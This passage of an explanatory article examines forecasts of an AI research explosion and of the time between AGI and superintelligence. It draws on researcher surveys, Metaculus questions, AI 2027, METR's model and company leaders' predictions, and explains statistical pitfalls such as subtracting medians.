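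Chan and colleagues report that the best systems can complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days. In some situations they are also better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models whether hard tasks would still prevent an explosion if AI learned to do them quickly. Chan and colleagues report its finding that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome these bottlenecks. But nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate, so it is unclear whether real automation would be fast enough.

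Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible and that the evidence for it is preliminary. Their paper matters partly because its authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who can see research that outsiders can't. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper doesn't independently confirm the earlier models. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their software improves, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. That information would allow much better estimates of r.

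Even with good data, it might be hard to tell early on whether progress was accelerating. *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, from October 2026, starts from the same equation as Chan and colleagues but criticizes it for giving a single date for the explosion, without showing how uncertain that date is or how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady growth. At r = 1.2, the first three doublings would take 4, 3.6 and 3.2 months. Epoch estimated that the training efficiency of language models doubled every eight months up to 2023, but the true figure could have been anywhere from five to 14 months. Measurements that rough would not reveal a drop from 4 months to 3.2. The doubling time would halve only after six doublings, about 18 months after AI had taken over the research.

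## What forecasters expect between AGI and superintelligence

Most surveys ask only when AGI will arrive, but a few also ask how long superintelligence would take after that. Typical answers range from a little over two years to well over ten, depending on who answers and how the question defines AGI and superintelligence.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2014), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, invited 549 people to take a survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 did. The survey defined human-level AI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. It asked respondents to assume that such a machine would exist one day. They then estimated the chance that, within two years and within 30 years of that day, a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions. PT-AI, a conference series on the philosophy and theory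 of AI, published the median answers:

| Group | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| People at conferences on AGI | 15% | 90% |
| People at a PT-AI conference | 10% | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 5% | 55% |
| The most cited AI researchers | 5% | 50% |
| **Everyone** | **10%** | **75%** |

Attendees of the AGI conferences were far more confident than the most cited researchers, perhaps because people who expect AGI are more likely to attend. These attendees gave 72 of the 170 answers, which helps explain why the overall figure is as high as 75%.

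The survey didn't include a question about the median interval. A straight line between a 10% probability at two years and 75% at 30 years reaches 50% after about 19 years, and a curve that rises faster at first would reach it after about ten. For the most cited researchers, the table gives a median of 30 years directly.

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers similar questions since 2016. It defines human-level AI more strictly, as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents estimated the chance that AI "vastly better than humans at all professions" would follow. In 2016, the median answers were 10% within two years of human-level AI and 50% within 30 years. The 30-year figure had risen to 60% by 2022.

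These answers look too low on a literal reading of the question, which counts AI as vastly better if it is either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. If running costs fell fourfold a year, as in Google DeepMind's more cautious estimate, AI that had just reached human level would be about a million times cheaper after ten years, and so would count as "vastly better" without becoming more intelligent. Most respondents presumably had intelligence in mind.

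*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some of them judged the argument that, once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. More than half of this group gave the argument roughly even or better odds of being right. Progress that fast would probably make the human-level stage short, though these respondents weren't forecasting superintelligence itself. The survey predates the first reasoning models, so researchers may think differently now.

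### The Metaculus question on the interval

On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, a user called casens asked how long after the creation of a weak form of AGI somebody would create the first superintelligent AI (*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, 2021).

| Date | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 months | 12 to 142 months | 283 |
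| July 2025 | 29.9 months | 8 to 120 months | 320 |
| October 2026 | 28.1 months | 8 to 117 months | 357 |

The latest median forecast for the time between AGI and superintelligence is about two years and four months. The forecasters put only half of the probability between eight months and almost ten years, and in July 2025 they put 12% on more than 50 years.

This superintelligence has to do anything people could do in 2021, at least as well as the best human in each field. If it can't yet do a task, it has a week to learn how or to design another system that can. The tasks include Nobel-level science, psychotherapy, cooking and professional sport. The definition is very broad but not especially deep, since equalling the best individuals is enough. A system that met it could still fall well short of Google DeepMind's tens of thousands of experts.

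An older question on the site concerns a superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions and presumably doesn't need physical skills. In October 2025, the median was 22.4 months for the oracle and 32.6 months for the superintelligence in casens's question. If the forecasters think that cooking, surgery and sport would take only about ten months longer, they are much more optimistic about robots than Yann LeCun is.

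### Two sets of tests for AGI

The interval begins with what Metaculus now calls "weakly general AI". The original wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to pass four tests:

- pass for a human in a conversation, well enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize
- get at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to
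- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) repeats a post by Ethan Mollick saying that by February 2026, the Atari game was the only test for weakly general AI still to be passed. But Mollick credits a different model with each of the other three tests, and the question requires one system to pass all four. A model trained on much of the internet has also probably seen more than ten SAT exams, which the question doesn't allow. The Atari game and a technicality in the rules may therefore be keeping the question open.

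Metaculus' harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also has four tests. The system has to pass for a human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, and assemble a model Ferrari with robot hands. It also has to average 90% on a large set of exam questions and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, also requires at least 75% in every exam subject. Metaculus has since dropped that condition, so a system can now pass the exam test despite a very low score in one subject.

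Neither list tests whether a system can remember what it did last week or learn a job, and a developer could train a system specifically for the tests.

### How definitions move the date

The median for weakly general AI was September 2027 in October 2026, and the median for the harder question was November 2030. Three months earlier, they had been August 2028 and October 2032. Other groups use stricter definitions and give much later dates:

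| What AI has to do | Who answered | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| The four easier tests | Metaculus, October 2026 | September 2027 |
| The four harder tests | Metaculus, October 2026 | November 2030 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers, October 2023 | 2047 |
| Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a professional at the 90th percentile | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
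| Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers, October 2023 | 2116 |

The third and fifth rows come from the same survey. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the two dates should be about the same. Instead, the date for occupations is 69 years later than the 2047 date for tasks, apparently because the two words make people think of different things. Quoting only the 2047 date leaves out the researchers' much later forecast for occupations. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a reanalysis of the survey, reports a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

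The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 as their median date for AGI if it arrives before 2100, which they thought had an 80% chance of happening. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and their overall median must be later.

Definitions don't explain all the differences between the groups. The harder Metaculus question requires a robot and the institute's definition doesn't, yet the institute's date is 20 years later. Its definition covers far more kinds of work, but the experts may expect slower progress than people who choose to forecast AGI in their spare time.

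### Why medians don't subtract

It is tempting to estimate the human-level stage by subtracting the median date of AGI from the median date of superintelligence. This can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a forecaster considers three scenarios equally likely:

| Scenario | AGI | Superintelligence | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2040 | 12 |
| B | 2032 | 2033 | 1 |
| C | 2036 | 2037 | 1 |
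| **Median** | **2032** | **2037** | **1** |

Subtracting the median dates gives five years, but the median interval is one year. The median date of AGI comes from scenario B and the median date of superintelligence from scenario C, so the five-year difference is not the interval in any one scenario. Subtracting the average dates does give the average interval, but averages are hard to use here because a small chance of an interval lasting centuries can dominate the result.

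Adding medians causes the same problem. On Metaculus, adding 28.1 months to September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for the harder version of AGI. This order makes no sense because a superintelligence that can cook and perform surgery could surely assemble a model car. Readers of *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* noticed this when the gap was about ten years, and one called it an inconsistency in the site's forecasts.

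A gap of ten months doesn't necessarily mean the forecasts are inconsistent. If the harder version of AGI arrived in the same year as superintelligence in all three scenarios above, its median would be 2037. Adding the median interval to the median date of the first AGI would give 2033, four years earlier, even though superintelligence never arrives before the harder version. A gap of ten years is harder to explain this way. Different groups of people also answered the questions, with about 1,900 forecasting the harder version of AGI and only 357 forecasting the interval.

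### *AI 2027* and later forecasts

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. In the scenario, AI becomes better than people at coding early in 2027, then at AI research as a whole. Superintelligence follows by about the end of the year, less than a year after the coding milestone.

When the story was published, the group considered 2027 the most likely single year but put more than half of the probability on later years, so the story's dates were never the group's medians. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) responds to news reports on the group's revised dates and traces the gradual shift in its estimates.

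The group now forecasts when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The AI Futures Project reported in August that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again. They still place the first milestone more than a year later than the story does.

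A later start doesn't imply a longer or shorter transition. An automated coder also doesn't have to be an AGI, so the time from automated coder to superintelligence could be much longer than the human-level stage.

The start date is very sensitive to the group's assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one number in the group's model moves the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The number determines whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can do is easier or harder than the last. METR's researcher suspects nobody can measure it well, and would rather rely on more direct evidence, such as how much AI speeds up people's work. The August update added evidence of this kind, along with AI companies' revenue.

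METR's simpler model stops before the transition to superintelligence. It treats software engineering and research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments, as one skill. The AI Futures Project separates them, and in its model, AI's superhuman taste then speeds up research further. The group can therefore also forecast the time between AGI and superintelligence, but to do so it must estimate how good AI's taste will become and how much that will speed up research.

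### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have a reasonable record on AI over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts were mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research. The respondents weren't typical, since 90% of them expected human-level AI by 2040, but that doesn't seem to have hurt their accuracy much. Benchmark scores one year ahead are also fairly easy to forecast because forecasters can extend a recent trend, but they have no such trend for the time between AGI and superintelligence.

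The longer-term record is worse. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the milestones that AI researchers had forecast in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, and counted six forecasts that were too early and six that were too late. Some of the errors are enormous. The researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021 and to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals by 2066. Given the claimed Riemann proof, the second forecast now looks about 40 years too late, while robots still struggle with housework. The researchers also had the two milestones in the wrong order, and the order affects how long a strict human-level stage would last.

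Metaculus forecasts for the harder version of AGI have also moved a lot. The median was mid-2057 in 2022 and October 2031 a year later, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. It was April 2030 in February 2025, rose to July 2032 in August 2025 and April 2033 in February 2026, then fell to November 2030 by October. Forecasters should respond to news, but people whose median moves by 26 years in one year can't have known much to begin with.

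By comparison, the interval forecast has hardly moved since mid-2025. The interval may depend less on the news, or few people may go back to the question. It isn't scheduled to resolve until 2200, so forecasters can't expect to learn from their mistakes. One reader of *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* argued that nobody had shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such periods. Another replied that some people had predicted recent AI progress much better than others. Both can be right, because a few good forecasters may have little effect on a crowd's median.

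Skill at forecasting other things may not help much either. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records, mostly on political and economic questions) gave about a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes little evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects or the distant future. A reply below *The case for AGI by 2030* adds that their forecasts of computing power were very wrong.

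Readers can also misunderstand a survey that the respondents understood. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23%. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress and corrected it after a critic objected. The expected share of the panel is different from the probability of rapid progress. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would say AI had progressed rapidly, the chance of a majority saying so would be zero.

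### Dates from company leaders

Company leaders tend to give the earliest dates. In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Elon Musk had predicted AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, and was certain that AI would surpass all humans combined by 2030. He therefore expected at most about five years between the two stages. Three months after his first date, the best model scored only 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3.

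These leaders need investors, who are more likely to fund AGI if it seems close. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects that as time passes, they keep predicting the breakthrough the same number of years away. According to FutureSearch, Amodei moved his predicted date later between 2025 and early 2026, but so did the Metaculus community and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who have no AI company to finance. Everyone on FutureSearch's list who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

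80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that one shouldn't ignore company leaders completely, because they see new models before anyone else does. That is a good reason to listen to them about the next year or two, but a much weaker reason to trust their forecasts of the time between AGI and superintelligence, since no company has yet built a system that everyone accepts as an AGI or watched one become superintelligent. Their interests are also less clear here, because a forecast of superintelligence within months of AGI might attract investors but could also alarm governments.
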